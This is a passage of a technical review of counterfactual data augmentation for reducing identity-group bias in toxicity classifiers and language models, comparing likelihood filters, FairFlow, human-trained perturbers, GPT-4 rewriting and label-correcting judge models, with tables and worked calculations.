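| Swaps with similar terms | 68.50 | 79.28 | 38.3 / 40.7 | 3.1 / 3.4 |
| Swaps with random words | 66.45 | 80.62 | 41.3 / 43.7 | 2.7 / 1.6 |
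| Likelihood filter | 73.31 | 81.99 | 37.5 / 42.8 | 2.4 / 2.0 |

The filter had the highest F1 score on both datasets, though on Gab it matched plain BERT. Every other form of logit pairing did worse there. On Stormfront the filter gained 3.5 points over plain BERT, while replacing identity terms with random words gained 2.1. The random words were not chosen to be plausible, so more than half of the filter's improvement may have come from teaching the classifier to rely less on the identity term.

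The filter greatly reduced the spread of false positive rates across groups on both datasets. The spread of true positive rates fell slightly on Gab but rose on Stormfront, and it stayed near 40 points for every method, so no method did much to stop classifiers from catching attacks on some groups and missing them on others. A low spread does not always mean a better classifier, because one that flags almost nothing would also treat every group alike. Swaps within a category brought the spread of false positive rates on Gab down to 0.2, but F1 fell to 62.10.

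These comparisons don't isolate the effect of plausibility. The filtered method used both hateful and harmless posts, while the "all swaps" method used only harmless ones. The filter also left fewer swaps per post. A control with the same number of swaps, chosen at random from the same posts, would have shown whether likelihood was responsible.

The 2020 version gave a less favourable result. It used a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text in both directions. On Stormfront, F1 was 53.38 without correction, 46.76 with logit pairing on all swaps of non-hateful posts, and 49.60 with the filter. Filtering therefore recovered less than half of the F1 lost to logit pairing.

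### Should the gap on stereotypes be large or small?

Both papers measured the CTF gap on sentences from StereoSet, a collection of written stereotypes, after swapping in other groups. In 2020 the team expected a fair classifier to have a larger gap on these sentences, because changing the group changes the meaning, but in 2021 they counted a smaller gap as fairer.

In 2020 the filter reduced the gap on stereotypes from 0.50 to 0.04, the same as on neutral templates, where a small gap was the aim. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggested that stereotypes are not always hateful, in which case there is no reason for a classifier to score the versions differently. In 2021 the filter reduced the gap from 2.22 to 0.75 with the Gab classifier and from 0.96 to 0.42 with the Stormfront classifier, and the paper reported this as an improvement.

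The 2021 result would be a failure by the 2020 standard. The filter was supposed to let the classifier tell groups apart when a stereotype depends on the group, but the small gaps are no evidence that it did. The classifier may have merged the identity terms, as Garg and colleagues' network did even though the penalty covered only some of the comments. StereoSet can't settle this because it doesn't record whether each swapped version is hateful.

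The 2021 figures are also hard to interpret. The main text defines the gap as a difference between raw scores, but the appendix describes an average of cosine similarities, which cannot exceed 1.

### The stereotypes inside the score

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used GPT-2 because it had absorbed stereotypes. They argue that to protect groups, a classifier needs information about which hateful claims people make about which groups. One of their examples is the Gab post "Women. lie. about. rape.", which GPT-2 rated less likely when any other group replaced women. A classifier that had to give the same score to a version about Canadians would lose useful information.

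This defence is reasonable for hateful posts, but the same rule also applies to harmless ones. *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022), which introduced a dataset for measuring bias, illustrates the problem with a model that assigns a higher probability to "John is an engineer" than to "Joan is an engineer". Suppose a training set has 90 sentences about male engineers and 10 about female ones, and the language model always assigns the male version a higher probability. Without the filter, two-sided augmentation would produce 100 of each. The filter would reject all 90 new sentences about women and accept all 10 about men, leaving 100 sentences about men and 10 about women. The share of sentences about women would fall from 10% to 9%, so the filtered data would be slightly more biased than the original.

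The filter would harm logit pairing less, since the 10 sentences about women would still be paired with male versions. But the classifier would get a tenth of the pairs it would have without the filter.

Filtering by likelihood can also remove a swap whose label is right. Bauer and colleagues used the rule to build their largest Dutch set, keeping about 22% of the possible swaps, assuming one identity term per post. They explain that in "all Moroccans should go back to their country", "Turks" is a likelier replacement than "Germans" under the rule, because Turks more often face this kind of discrimination in the Netherlands. But most careful readers would call the sentence hateful about Germans too, so the rule would discard a correctly labeled swap because it is unusual.

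Newer models have such preferences as well. *WarBias* (2026) tests six language models on stereotypes about war veterans and people displaced within their own country. In Ukrainian, Gemma-3-12B preferred stereotypes about displaced people to sentences countering them in 74% of cases, after a correction for wording. For the same sentences machine-translated into English, the figure was 51%. A filter's decisions could therefore depend on the language of the text as well as the group it describes.

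### When a model prefers one group for everything

A higher likelihood need not reflect a stereotype at all. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, scored sentences in four languages with nine models. For one pair of groups, Llama-3.1-8B gave these average log-likelihoods per token, a token being a word or piece of a word:

| Words after the group | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
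| "are good at math" | −3.15 | −2.82 |
| "are bad at math" | −3.26 | −2.78 |

The model rates the version with "girls" as more likely in both rows. A filter using these scores would accept changing "boys" to "girls" in either sentence and reject the reverse, regardless of the sentence's meaning. Across models and languages, 17% to 30% of the stereotypes showed this contradiction.

To remove a general preference for one group, Stepanova and colleagues subtract the second row's difference from the first:

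$$(-3.15 + 2.82) - (-3.26 + 2.78) = 0.15.$$

The positive result means that the model does associate boys slightly more with being good at maths. Using this method in a filter would require an opposite for every training sentence. That is feasible for short stereotypes, for which language models wrote opposites that native speakers almost always accepted, but it would be much harder for a rambling forum post. The corrected scores also depended on wording. When the researchers randomly split the paraphrases of each stereotype into two halves, the stereotype rankings from the two halves correlated at only 0.6 to 0.7.

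### Grammar and frequency in one number

A sentence's likelihood depends on both how common its message is and how well the sentence expresses it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) show in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* why this makes a single cut-off unreliable. GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the correct "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about several moons. For a similar reason, a model might assign a higher probability to "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself". If a program replaced "Cordelia" with "he" but left "herself" unchanged, the faulty sentence could then pass the filter.

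Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences and tested whether likelihood could separate them. With GPT-2 and the far larger Llama-3-70B, a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. Both models did better, at about 80%, when each sentence was compared with a version of itself that differed only in grammar. Hu and colleagues argue that likelihood is informative about grammar when two sentences have nearly the same meaning. An identity swap deliberately changes the meaning, so a low score could reflect either bad grammar or an uncommon subject, and a likelihood filter can't distinguish the two.

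Word frequency affects bias measurements too. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) found correlations of 0.28 to 0.41 between models' preference for stereotypical words and how common those words are in books.

Names add another problem because language models store common names as single tokens and split rarer ones into pieces, so "Emily" may be one token and "Emilee" two. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked the vocabularies of 12 models. Among 7,469 fairly common first names, 47% of those associated with White Americans were a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 18% of those associated with Black Americans. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the names' frequency and length.

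Each extra piece of a name adds another negative number to the log-likelihood, though this number is often close to zero because the second piece is easy to predict from the first. Split names also tend to be rare, and a rule based on the sum will usually reject a swap from a common name to a rare one. A filter for name swaps could therefore remove many sentences about Black people before training begins.

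### Changing the cut-off

The simplest change is a tolerance margin $\tau$, which lets through counterfactuals that are slightly less likely than the original:

$$\log P(x') \geq \log P(x) - \tau.$$

In the example about Mexicans, a margin of 1 would admit the version about Arabs, and a margin of 4 would also admit the one about women. Neither of the filter's two papers tried a margin, but researchers have tuned similar cut-offs on other tasks. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation via Perspective Transition for Open-Domain Dialogues* (2022) chose the perplexity threshold that best separated real conversational replies from randomly chosen ones. For identity swaps, random text would be too easy to reject, so a better test set would contain swaps that people had checked for changed labels.

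A margin could also limit increases in likelihood. The team's stated aim in 2021 was to preserve the likelihood of the original, which suggests a two-sided rule:

$$|\log P(x') - \log P(x)| \leq \tau.$$

Such a rule might stop the swap from Christians to Jews in the sentence about banks, if the accusation is much more likely than the original remark. It would also reject some good counterfactuals. With a margin of 1, for example, it would discard the version about immigrants, which scores 2.5 above the original.

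A fixed perplexity limit for all sentences is riskier, because it penalises anyone whose writing differs from the model's training text. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 filters for language models' training data on web pages in African American Language and in White Mainstream English. Thirteen of them were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language. The 16 included toxicity and language detectors as well as a perplexity filter, so the result is better evidence about automatic filtering in general than about perplexity. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) warns that removing unusual text risks losing minority data, although its evidence concerned programming code in a mostly English collection.

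An advantage of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' rule is that it compares each swapped sentence with its original. Both are in the same dialect, so unusual grammar or spelling lowers both scores and has little effect on the comparison.

### Correcting for length, frequency and group

Length normalisation divides a sentence's log-likelihood by its number of tokens, as perplexity does, and this can reverse a result. In *WarBias*, the sentences that countered a stereotype were usually longer than the stereotype, so summed log-likelihoods favoured the stereotype in 78% to 94% of cases. Per-token averages favoured it in 15% to 63%.

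Identity swaps change the length much less, but they can still have this effect when a name is split into several tokens. Suppose a sentence with "Emily" has 10 tokens and a log-likelihood of −40, and the version with "Emilee" has 11 tokens and −43. The "Emily" sentence has the higher total, but the "Emilee" sentence has the higher average per token (−3.91 against −4.00) because the second piece of the name is easy to predict. *AmchiBias* (2026), a test of stereotypes about groups in Goa, addresses split words in models that fill in blanks. When it scores one piece of a word, it also hides the later pieces, which would otherwise make that piece easier to guess.

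A correction for word frequency goes further. One formula, called SLOR, subtracts the log-likelihood that the sentence would have if each word's probability depended only on its overall frequency, $P_u$, and then divides by the length:

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(x) = \frac{\log P(x) - \log P_u(x)}{|x|}.$$

Hu and colleagues found that SLOR and the average per token separated good sentences from bad ones better than the raw sum did, though still poorly. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) notes that for some models, correcting only for length matched people's ratings better than SLOR did.

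Another option is to score only the other words, based on how likely they are given the group word. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), a stereotype benchmark, does this so that "John" doesn't score higher than "Shaniqua" just because it is more common. In the example about Mexicans, the other words score −27.5 in the original and −27.3 in the version about Arabs, so that version would now pass. The version about women would still fail, at −33.5, even though "women" is the most common of the four group words. This correction comes closest to what the filter is meant to measure. But a model like GPT-2 scores each word using only the words before it, so the method fails when the group word comes last, as in "I can't stand Mexicans". *CrowS-Pairs* avoids this by using models that take into account the words on both sides.

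*WarBias* corrects its scores by subtracting the log-likelihood of a control sentence in which "people" replaces the group. This works for comparing two different statements about one group, but it can't help a filter that compares two groups in one statement. Both versions have the same control sentence $x_n$, which cancels out:

$$[\log P(x') - \log P(x_n)] - [\log P(x) - \log P(x_n)] = \log P(x') - \log P(x).$$

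A filter could instead use a separate threshold for each group. A developer might score each identity term in many neutral sentences and subtract its average score, so that rare terms no longer start at a disadvantage. Accepting the same share of swaps for every group would be simpler, but Görge and colleagues' program produced far fewer acceptable swaps for religion than for gender, so a quota that suited gender would admit mostly bad sentences about religion. The large differences between terms' ranks on Gab are a reason to try separate thresholds, but the team that measured them used one rule for all 77 terms.

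Asking a language model directly whether a sentence is acceptable may work better than scoring the sentence's likelihood. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compared both approaches on general statements about kinds of things. SLOR scores from six models correlated with people's judgements at 0.29 to 0.43, while the models' direct answers correlated at 0.51 to 0.84. Hu and colleagues caution that direct questions underestimate models' grammatical ability. But filtering counterfactuals also requires judging truth and context, and a question can specify which of these to consider.

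## Rewriting the sentence or correcting the label

Filtering removes faulty counterfactuals without replacing them. When Görge and colleagues' simpler program swapped religions, a human judge accepted only 6% of its decisions, so a strict filter would leave few new sentences about the groups that need them. Repair keeps the example by correcting the sentence or its label. Anthony "teaching herself some Python" needs one word changed. "That's so straight" is already good English and needs only the label "harmless". "Give me a gay answer" needs rewriting before anyone can label it.

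### How FairFlow repairs a swap

Tokpo and Calders designed FairFlow to write counterfactuals without a hand-made word list or human-written examples. The user supplies one pair of words, such as "she" and "he", and the method then runs in four steps:

1. A small classifier learns to tell "she" from "he" by their embeddings, which BERT computes for each word in its context. Any other word that the classifier confidently assigns to one side, such as "countess", joins the list of group words.
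2. A second network finds a partner for each word. It transforms the embedding so that the first few numbers hold the gender information, replaces those numbers with the average for the other gender, and transforms the result back. The partner that comes up most often across a word's occurrences goes on the list.
3. A program swaps the listed words. ELECTRA, a model trained to spot words that don't belong in a text, then looks for any that are improbable in their new context. The program blanks these out, and BART, a language model trained to restore damaged text, fills the gaps.
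4. Another copy of BART trains on the pairs of original and repaired sentences until it can write a counterfactual directly from an original.

The third step blanks out word $t_i$ if its probability given the rest of the sentence is below a threshold $\theta$:

$$P(t_i \mid \text{all the other words}) < \theta.$$

Suppose the original sentence is "The women are duchesses" and the list contains "women" but not "duchesses". The swap gives "The men are duchesses", which Tokpo and Calders use as an example of a sentence to repair. ELECTRA processes the last word in two pieces, "duchess" and "es", and flags the first as improbable. The program blanks out both pieces, since a leftover "es" would make no sense, and BART might fill the gap with "dukes". "The women are duchesses" and "The men are dukes" then form one training pair for the rewriter.

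BART fills the gap without access to the original sentence, so it could equally produce "The men are tired". In a toxicity dataset, the blanked word might be the insult, and a milder replacement would make the copied label wrong. If the threshold is too high, the program could also blank out "nurse" in "He is a nurse" and BART could fill in "doctor", which would restore the stereotype that the swap was meant to weaken.

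The automatic word list also has faults. It changes "human" to "female", "widow" to "man" and "Jesus" to "Mary", so a literal swap would turn "human rights" into "female rights". ELECTRA may not flag that phrase, because it is fluent.

Still, the finished rewriter, FairFlow, handles some sentences much better than a word swap. Given a biography of a woman who won the Miss Earth contest, the plain swap produced a man who won "Miss Earth" and joined a list of the world's "most beautiful boys", while FairFlow wrote "Mr Earth" and "most handsome boys". With "catholic" and "muslim" as the starting pair, FairFlow changed a man's conversion in 1579 from Roman Catholicism to "Sunni Islam", while an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had him convert from Islam to Islam.

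### Better sentences and remaining bias

To see whether repair reduced bias, Tokpo and Calders trained BERT to predict whether the subject of a biography worked in a mostly male or mostly female profession, whether a comment was toxic, and which group of European states a human rights case was against. They sampled the biographies and comments to create a gender bias in the training data and left the court cases fairly balanced. The table gives the perplexity of the biographies under GPT-2 and the difference in true positive rates between texts about women and texts about men.

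| Training data | Perplexity, biographies | Difference, biographies | Difference, toxicity | Difference, court cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 41.02 | 0.133 | 0.120 | 0.000 |
| Plain swaps | 43.51 | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Rewriter trained on plain swaps | 47.59 | 0.051 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| Rewriter trained on repaired swaps, manual word list | 42.77 | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Full FairFlow, automatic word list | 39.86 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.010 |

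Plain swaps, with their faults left in, removed 59% of the difference on biographies and 92% on toxicity. Repairing the swaps from a manual list raised these figures to 67% and 96%. The full method removed 57% and 67%, less than plain swaps in both cases. On toxicity, this may be partly because it changed the gender less reliably. According to a separate classifier, it succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 79% for plain swaps.

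Fluency was a poor predictor of how much bias remained. Full FairFlow produced the most fluent biographies but left the largest difference of the four augmented versions on both biased datasets. The rewriter trained on plain swaps had the worst perplexity, having copied faults such as the male "Miss Earth" from its training data, but on biographies it left slightly less bias than the swaps did. FairFlow's biographies had a lower perplexity than the human originals, which suggests that the rewriter also smoothed out wording that needed no correction.

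The court cases are only weak evidence against plain swaps. The swaps created a difference of 0.030 in true positive rate between genders where there had been none, but the test set had only about 1,000 texts, with roughly 250 per gender in the positive class, so the difference amounts to seven or eight cases. The toxicity test set was about the same size, and the advantage of repaired over plain swaps there is about one comment. On biographies it is about 11 in 1,000. Tokpo and Calders give no margins of error. Their results are good evidence that imperfect swaps reduce gender bias, but weak evidence that repairing them reduces it further.

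### A rewriter trained on human examples

In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) took the more expensive approach of paying people to write the training pairs. Over five months, 524 crowdworkers produced 98,583 rewrites that changed a person's gender, race or age. The researchers trained a BART model, called the perturber, on these rewrites. The perturber takes a text, one word in it that marks a person's group, and a new group, and rewrites the text to match.

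The perturber is meant to change only the words that refer to the selected person. Given "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her", it changed the first woman to a man and correctly left the friend as "her". One rule-based program produced "kiss him friends cheek" and changed the friend to a man too, while another changed nothing. On a larger test, the perturber's output differed from a human rewrite by 5.2 words on average, compared with 7.9 and 9.3 for the two programs.

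It can also adjust details that depend on the change. In one sentence, it changed a narrator about to turn eleven into a twenty-year-old, and also changed "most boys my age" to "most men my age". The crowdworker who rewrote the same sentence made the narrator eighteen but left "boys" unchanged.

Qian and colleagues replaced training sentences with the perturber's rewrites, kept the original labels, and trained models on tasks such as judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases. When the perturber then altered the people in the test sentences, these models changed their answers 3.5% of the time, compared with 4.3% for models trained on the originals. Average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The same perturber produced both the training and the test rewrites, so the models may have become familiar with its style. The study also didn't compare these models with ones trained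 on rule-based swaps, so it doesn't show whether the perturber's better rewriting mattered.

Even a perfect rewrite can have the wrong label. Qian and colleagues warn that some definitions of hate speech cover only attacks on minoritised groups, so a hateful sentence about women may no longer count as hateful when it is rewritten to be about men. The perturber can also produce false history, as when it changed a passage about Queen Victoria into one about "King Victor". Such a change is harmless in many tasks, but not in training data for a misinformation detector.

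### Asking a general language model

Current language models can rewrite a sentence from instructions alone. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, Karri and Mallireddy (2025) had GPT-4 write two counterfactuals of each sentence. They instructed it to keep the meaning and the label, change only words that mark the group, add no facts and avoid stereotypes.

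A program then checks each result. It rejects any sentence that is ungrammatical, much longer than the original, a near-duplicate, or flagged by a toxicity or stereotype detector. It also checks that the new group is present and that the words the label depends on are still there. If the label doesn't depend on particular words, a classifier must predict the original label with at least 0.75 confidence. People review about 5% of the accepted sentences.

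The experiment was much simpler than the procedure. A logistic regression classifier had to predict whether a sentence mentioned cash.

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Sentences about men | Sentences about women | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 96.7% | 98.6% | 91.3% | 7.2 points |
| Plain swaps added | 95.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 0.7 points |
| GPT-4 rewrites added | 99.1% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 1.9 points |

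Plain swaps left a smaller gender gap than rewrites, but rewrites gave higher accuracy for both men and women. Karri and Mallireddy conclude that rewriting offers the better balance.

However, the accuracy figures are hard to compare because the classifiers seem to have been tested on different sentences. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies for men and women. If every sentence is about one or the other, the first row implies that 74% of the test sentences were about men, and the last row implies 47%. If the last test set contained GPT-4's rewrites, it may have been easier for a classifier trained on similar rewrites.

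The task also provides little evidence about label noise. Changing "he" to "she" cannot affect whether a sentence mentions cash, so every copied label was right as long as the word "cash" remained. Searching for that word would probably have solved the task without any training.

### What a rewrite changes unasked

Karri and Mallireddy's own demonstrations show how a rewrite can depart from its instructions. In one, bridesmaids help a bride zip up her wedding dress. A plain swap puts the groom in a wedding dress. The LGSA version has the groomsmen help him "fasten his tie", which is more plausible but describes a different event. In another example, an obstetrician tells "her patient that she should avoid heavy lifting during the third trimester". The LGSA version keeps the patient female and drops the only word that gave the doctor's gender. This paraphrase is fluent but contains no swap,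 so it does nothing to balance the data.

Tokpo and Calders also noticed that ChatGPT tended to skip some names, especially those of public figures. This sometimes produced ungrammatical text, though it avoided inventing false facts about real people.

Changes in style are harder to spot by reading individual sentences. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had language models rewrite chatbots' answers with one trait changed, to study the reward models that score such answers. The rewriters also altered tone, length and grammar, and GPT-4o corrected typos nearly every time, whatever trait it was meant to change. If most training comments about a small group are rewrites, tidy prose could become a sign of that group. If the rewriter also softens insults, some of the toxic labels copied from the original comments will be wrong.

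Their solution is to rewrite twice. Let $R(x, B)$ be a rewrite of text $x$ so that it is about group B, and let $f$ be the score that some model gives a text. For an original about group A, the method measures the effect of the group as

$$f(R(x, B)) - f(R(R(x, B), A)).$$

Suppose a toxicity classifier gives a badly typed comment about group A a score of 0.60. A tidier rewrite about group B scores 0.50, and rewriting that version to be about A again gives 0.52. The group appears to change the score by 0.10 if we compare the original with the first rewrite, but by only 0.02 if we compare the two rewrites, which suggests that the other 0.08 came from the tidying.

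This method works if the rewriter makes the same unrequested changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the score independently of the group. Neither is certain for social groups, since a language model might make text about elderly people more formal than text about teenagers. Reber and colleagues use the method for measurement, but training data could also include both the first and second rewrites as a precaution, so that both groups have text in the rewriter's style. This would not correct facts that the rewriter changed or restore insults that it softened.

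### Comparing a counterfactual with its original

A label can be corrected only where it is separate from the text. Language models, the subject of *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026), train on text without separate labels, so an unrealistic counterfactual can only be rewritten or discarded.

A classifier already trained on the originals is the easiest source of new labels, but its bias is the reason for using CDA. Garg and colleagues' uncorrected model scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 for toxicity, so it would relabel harmless counterfactuals like this one as toxic.

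In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues trained a second classifier, $h$, to compare each counterfactual $x'$ with its original $x$. It also receives the original's human label $y$ and the first classifier's predictions for both sentences:

$$y' = h(x, x', y, f(x), f(x')).$$

One of their examples is the film review "This movie is full of grace", labelled positive. A text generator might change "grace" to "mistakes" or "finesse". A person has already judged the rest of the sentence, so $h$ only has to learn whether the edit reverses the opinion. It can also learn from human-labelled examples when the first classifier is unreliable. For example, that classifier might label "This movie was supposed to be amazing" positive because it contains "amazing".

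People labelled 100 of 1,000 counterfactuals, and $h$ labelled the other 900. The researchers then trained a sentiment classifier on all 1,000 and tested it on text from other sources. The table shows its error rates in percent.

| Source of the other labels | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals used | 9.2 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 15.2 |
| Copied from the original | 11.3 | 15.9 | 21.5 | 15.4 |
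| First classifier | 9.3 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 15.5 |
| $h$, without the first classifier's predictions | 8.0 | 14.3 | 18.1 | 14.2 |
| $h$, with those predictions | 7.2 | 13.1 | 17.2 | 13.6 |
| $h$, with those predictions and newly generated sentences | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

The counterfactuals did more harm than good on all four sources when their labels were copied, even though the researchers had reversed the label wherever the edit was a negation. They helped on all four when $h$ supplied the labels. The number of counterfactuals stayed the same, and the labels were the main difference in every row but the last, so the experiment is unusually direct evidence that wrong copied labels can damage a classifier. In the last row, the generator also wrote new sentences of the kind that $h$ found hardest to label.

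These edits included negations, insertions and deletions, and none was designed to swap a social group. Such edits change the label of a review far more often than changing "he" to "she" does, which affects whether relabelling is worthwhile.

### When relabelling adds errors

Let $\delta$ be the share of copied labels that are wrong, as before. Suppose a relabelling program corrects a share $s$ of the wrong labels but also changes a share $e$ of the right ones. The share of wrong labels afterwards is

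$$\delta(1 - s) + (1 - \delta)e.$$

This is lower than $\delta$ only if

$$\delta > \frac{e}{s + e}.$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $e = 0.05$, relabelling helps only if more than 5.9% of the copied labels are wrong. In the earlier example, 150 of the 1,000 comments copied from group A to group B had wrong labels. Relabelling would leave about 73 wrong, with errors split more evenly between the two directions, and would raise the effective cut-off for B from 0.40 to 0.49, close to the correct 0.50. If only 20 labels had been wrong, relabelling would increase that number to 53.

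A low error rate also makes it hard to train $h$. If 5% of swaps need a new label, 100 human-labelled swaps will contain about five that $h$ should detect. A developer could find more examples by having people label the swaps most likely to be asymmetric, such as those of toxic comments that use stereotypes.

$h$ may be able to apply some of what it learns from one kind of edit to another. When Balashankar and colleagues left negations out of $h$'s training, the sentiment classifier's error rate on negated sentences rose only from 2.2% to 2.5%. It rose to 11.2% when they also left negations out of the sentiment classifier's training. It is less clear that $h$ could learn from edits to film reviews that changing "That's so gay" to "That's so straight" removes an insult, because that takes knowledge of how people use the word "gay".

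### Which model should judge the label

A large language model has some of that knowledge and needs no training examples, so it is an obvious choice for checking labels. *Truth or Twist?* compared 15 judge models, including smaller classifiers, on counterfactuals meant to change the label. Ninety people also judged samples of 45 counterfactuals for each combination of generator, writing method and dataset. The paper measured the label flip rate, which is the share of counterfactuals whose label had changed according to the judge.

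This rate depended heavily on the judge. For 45 news articles that the language model Qwen2.5-32B wrote to belong to a new topic, people put the rate at 62%, Microsoft's language model Phi-4 put it at 71%, and a BERT classifier trained on that news dataset put it at 31%. The difference between Phi-4 and the people is only four articles, but BERT missed about half the changes that people saw. BERT was far better than Phi-4 at classifying ordinary articles from the same dataset, so accuracy on ordinary text is a poor way to choose a judge.

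The judges whose results were most often closest to people's came from a different model family than the generator and had not been trained on the dataset. Even the best choices of judge differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average. Judges usually found fewer changed labels than people did in natural language inference and more in film reviews.

Human labels can also be unreliable, especially for senseless text. In one article, a baseball pitcher "struck out 14 deals" and ended "a nine-game losing streak in the stock market". The possible labels included "sports" and "business", and neither is clearly right. Forcing a judge to choose one hides the fault in the sentence. An "unclear" option would let a program send such a sentence back for rewriting or discard it.

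Judges that agreed more with people did not reliably produce better classifiers. The researchers trained BERT on counterfactuals labelled by each judge and tested the resulting classifiers on human-labelled counterfactuals. The judges' ranking by agreement with people correlated with the classifiers' ranking at 0.41 on news, and only weakly on the other two datasets.

When a counterfactual swaps social groups, the judge's own bias can also affect the label. If a developer relabelled counterfactuals with one of the models that Wang and Song found more likely to miss hateful statements about women, that bias would become part of the training data. Checking each proposed label change with a second model would help only if the two models did not share the bias.

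Checking a small sample by hand can show whether relabelling is needed. *UNMASK* uses GPT-4o to make edits that remove a misleading feature without changing the label, and Qwen3-32B to judge them. When the judge rejects an edit, GPT-4o receives the reason and tries again. People who checked 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept the right label, including 49 of the 50 from a toxicity-detection dataset of online comments. If only about 2% of the comments are mislabelled, a relabelling program with the hypothetical accuracy above would add more wrong labels to them than it removed.

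## Filtering swapped text before fine-tuning a language model

A language model's training text has no separate labels to correct, so developers have to deal with faulty swaps before training. Two recent studies did so for fine-tuning, in which a model trained on a huge body of text is trained further on a much smaller one. They tested quality differently, and neither fully separated the effect of better sentences from the effects of other changes.

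### Checking each swap with a language model

Görge and colleagues worked with Small Heap, a collection of 50 million tokens of web text, news and Wikipedia articles. They began by measuring how unevenly the text mentions different groups. If words for group $i$ make up a share $s_i$ of all the group words, and there are $M$ groups, the imbalance is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \left| s_i - \frac{1}{M} \right|.$$

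Small Heap contains 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones. The male share is 71.6%, which gives an imbalance of 0.216. Equal shares would give 0, and a text with only male words would give 0.5.

A program first removes sentences that it scores as strong stereotypes. It then applies one of two versions of CDA. The plain version goes through the remaining sentences and, with a probability of one half, replaces words for the larger group with random words for a smaller one. The checked version adds four steps:

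1. It skips sentences that contain a year or a political or historical term.
2. It estimates how many sentences must change to balance the groups, and aims for that number.
3. In 80% of cases, a language model chooses the replacement that best fits the sentence. In the other 20%, the program chooses at random to keep some variety.
4. A language model compares the new sentence with the original and accepts it only if it is both grammatical and factually correct.

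In both versions, the counterfactual replaces its original in the training text.

The factual test is hard to apply to news. One sentence reported that a Catholic school had fired a teacher after she named her female partner in an obituary. The plain version changed "Catholic" to "muni", and the checked version changed it to "Hindu". The Hindu version is fluent but no longer describes what happened. A strict judge would have to reject almost every swap in a true report about real people, so the test can work only if the judge is lenient about such changes.

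### What the ratings measure

One person rated samples of 100 sentences for grammar, fact and context. The table shows the share of correct decisions, the number of swaps and the swaps' effect on the imbalance.

| Attribute | Method | Sentences swapped | Imbalance before and after | Reduction | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Plain | 189,667 | 0.216 → 0.121 | 44% | 40% |
| Gender | Checked | 80,279 | 0.216 → 0.080 | 63% | 77% |
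| Age | Plain | 18,056 | 0.355 → 0.054 | 85% | 23% |
| Age | Checked | 1,306 | 0.355 → 0.334 | 6% | 78% |
| Religion | Plain | 6,124 | 0.409 → 0.217 | 47% | 6% |
| Religion | Checked | 1,216 | 0.409 → 0.378 | 7% | 46% |

The checks improved the ratings for all three attributes. With 100 sentences, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points, far smaller than the differences between the methods. But only one person rated the sentences, so it is unknown how often others would have agreed. Görge and colleagues write that the checked version exceeds 70% correctness, which is true for gender and age but not for religion.

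These figures count correct refusals to swap as well as correct swaps, so they do not measure the share of good sentences in the new training text. The checked version changed only about 2% of the sentences that mentioned age. If the rated sample had the same proportion, it contained two or three swaps, and the 78% is almost no evidence of their quality. A program that never swapped anything would also score well wherever most sentences are unsuitable for swapping. Separate ratings for swaps and refusals would have shown how many faulty sentences remained.

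### The cost in coverage

To balance the three age groups, the program would have had to turn about 21,800 words for young people into words for middle-aged or old people. The checked version changed only 1,306 sentences, so the imbalance barely changed. It did little better for religion. Writers seldom mention age or religion unless it matters to the subject.

The checks probably rejected good sentences as well. If the 23% rating for plain age swaps applies to the swaps themselves, about 4,150 of the 18,056 were acceptable, more than three times the checked version's total output. The comparison is rough because words are chosen differently in the two versions, but it suggests a less strict filter could have kept more useful text.

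A filter can also leave gender imbalance unchanged in particular subjects. The list of political terms includes "president", "senator", "governor" and "mayor", so the checked version never swaps gender in a sentence that contains one of these words. This avoids inventing female presidents, but it also preserves the male majority in political text. The overall imbalance score does not show this, because swaps in text about sport or business can offset the lack of swaps in political text.

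Görge and colleagues propose making the balance between plausibility and coverage adjustable. The right setting would depend on how the model is used. An invented mayor matters more in a model that answers factual questions than in one that only has to learn that women can be mayors.

### When plain swapping went too far

For gender, the checked version made fewer than half as many swaps as the plain version and still ended with a lower imbalance, probably because plain swapping overcorrected.

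The text began with 592,243 male and 235,461 female words, so making the numbers equal would take about 178,000 word changes. The plain version changed 189,667 sentences, each of which must have contained at least one changed word. Its final imbalance of 0.121 means that either 38% or 62% of the gendered words were female. Reaching 38% would have taken only about 78,000 changes, fewer than the number of changed sentences, so the final share was almost certainly about 62%.

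Görge and colleagues report the size of each imbalance after swapping but not its direction, so the checked version's imbalance of 0.080 could mean a female share of either 42% or 58%. A share of 42% would require about 1.4 changed words per sentence, and 58% would require about 3.0. The relevant sentences contained about 1.6 gendered words on average, so 42% is much more likely. These calculations ignore the small share of sentences that the stereotype filter removed.

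### Fine-tuning on unaltered text

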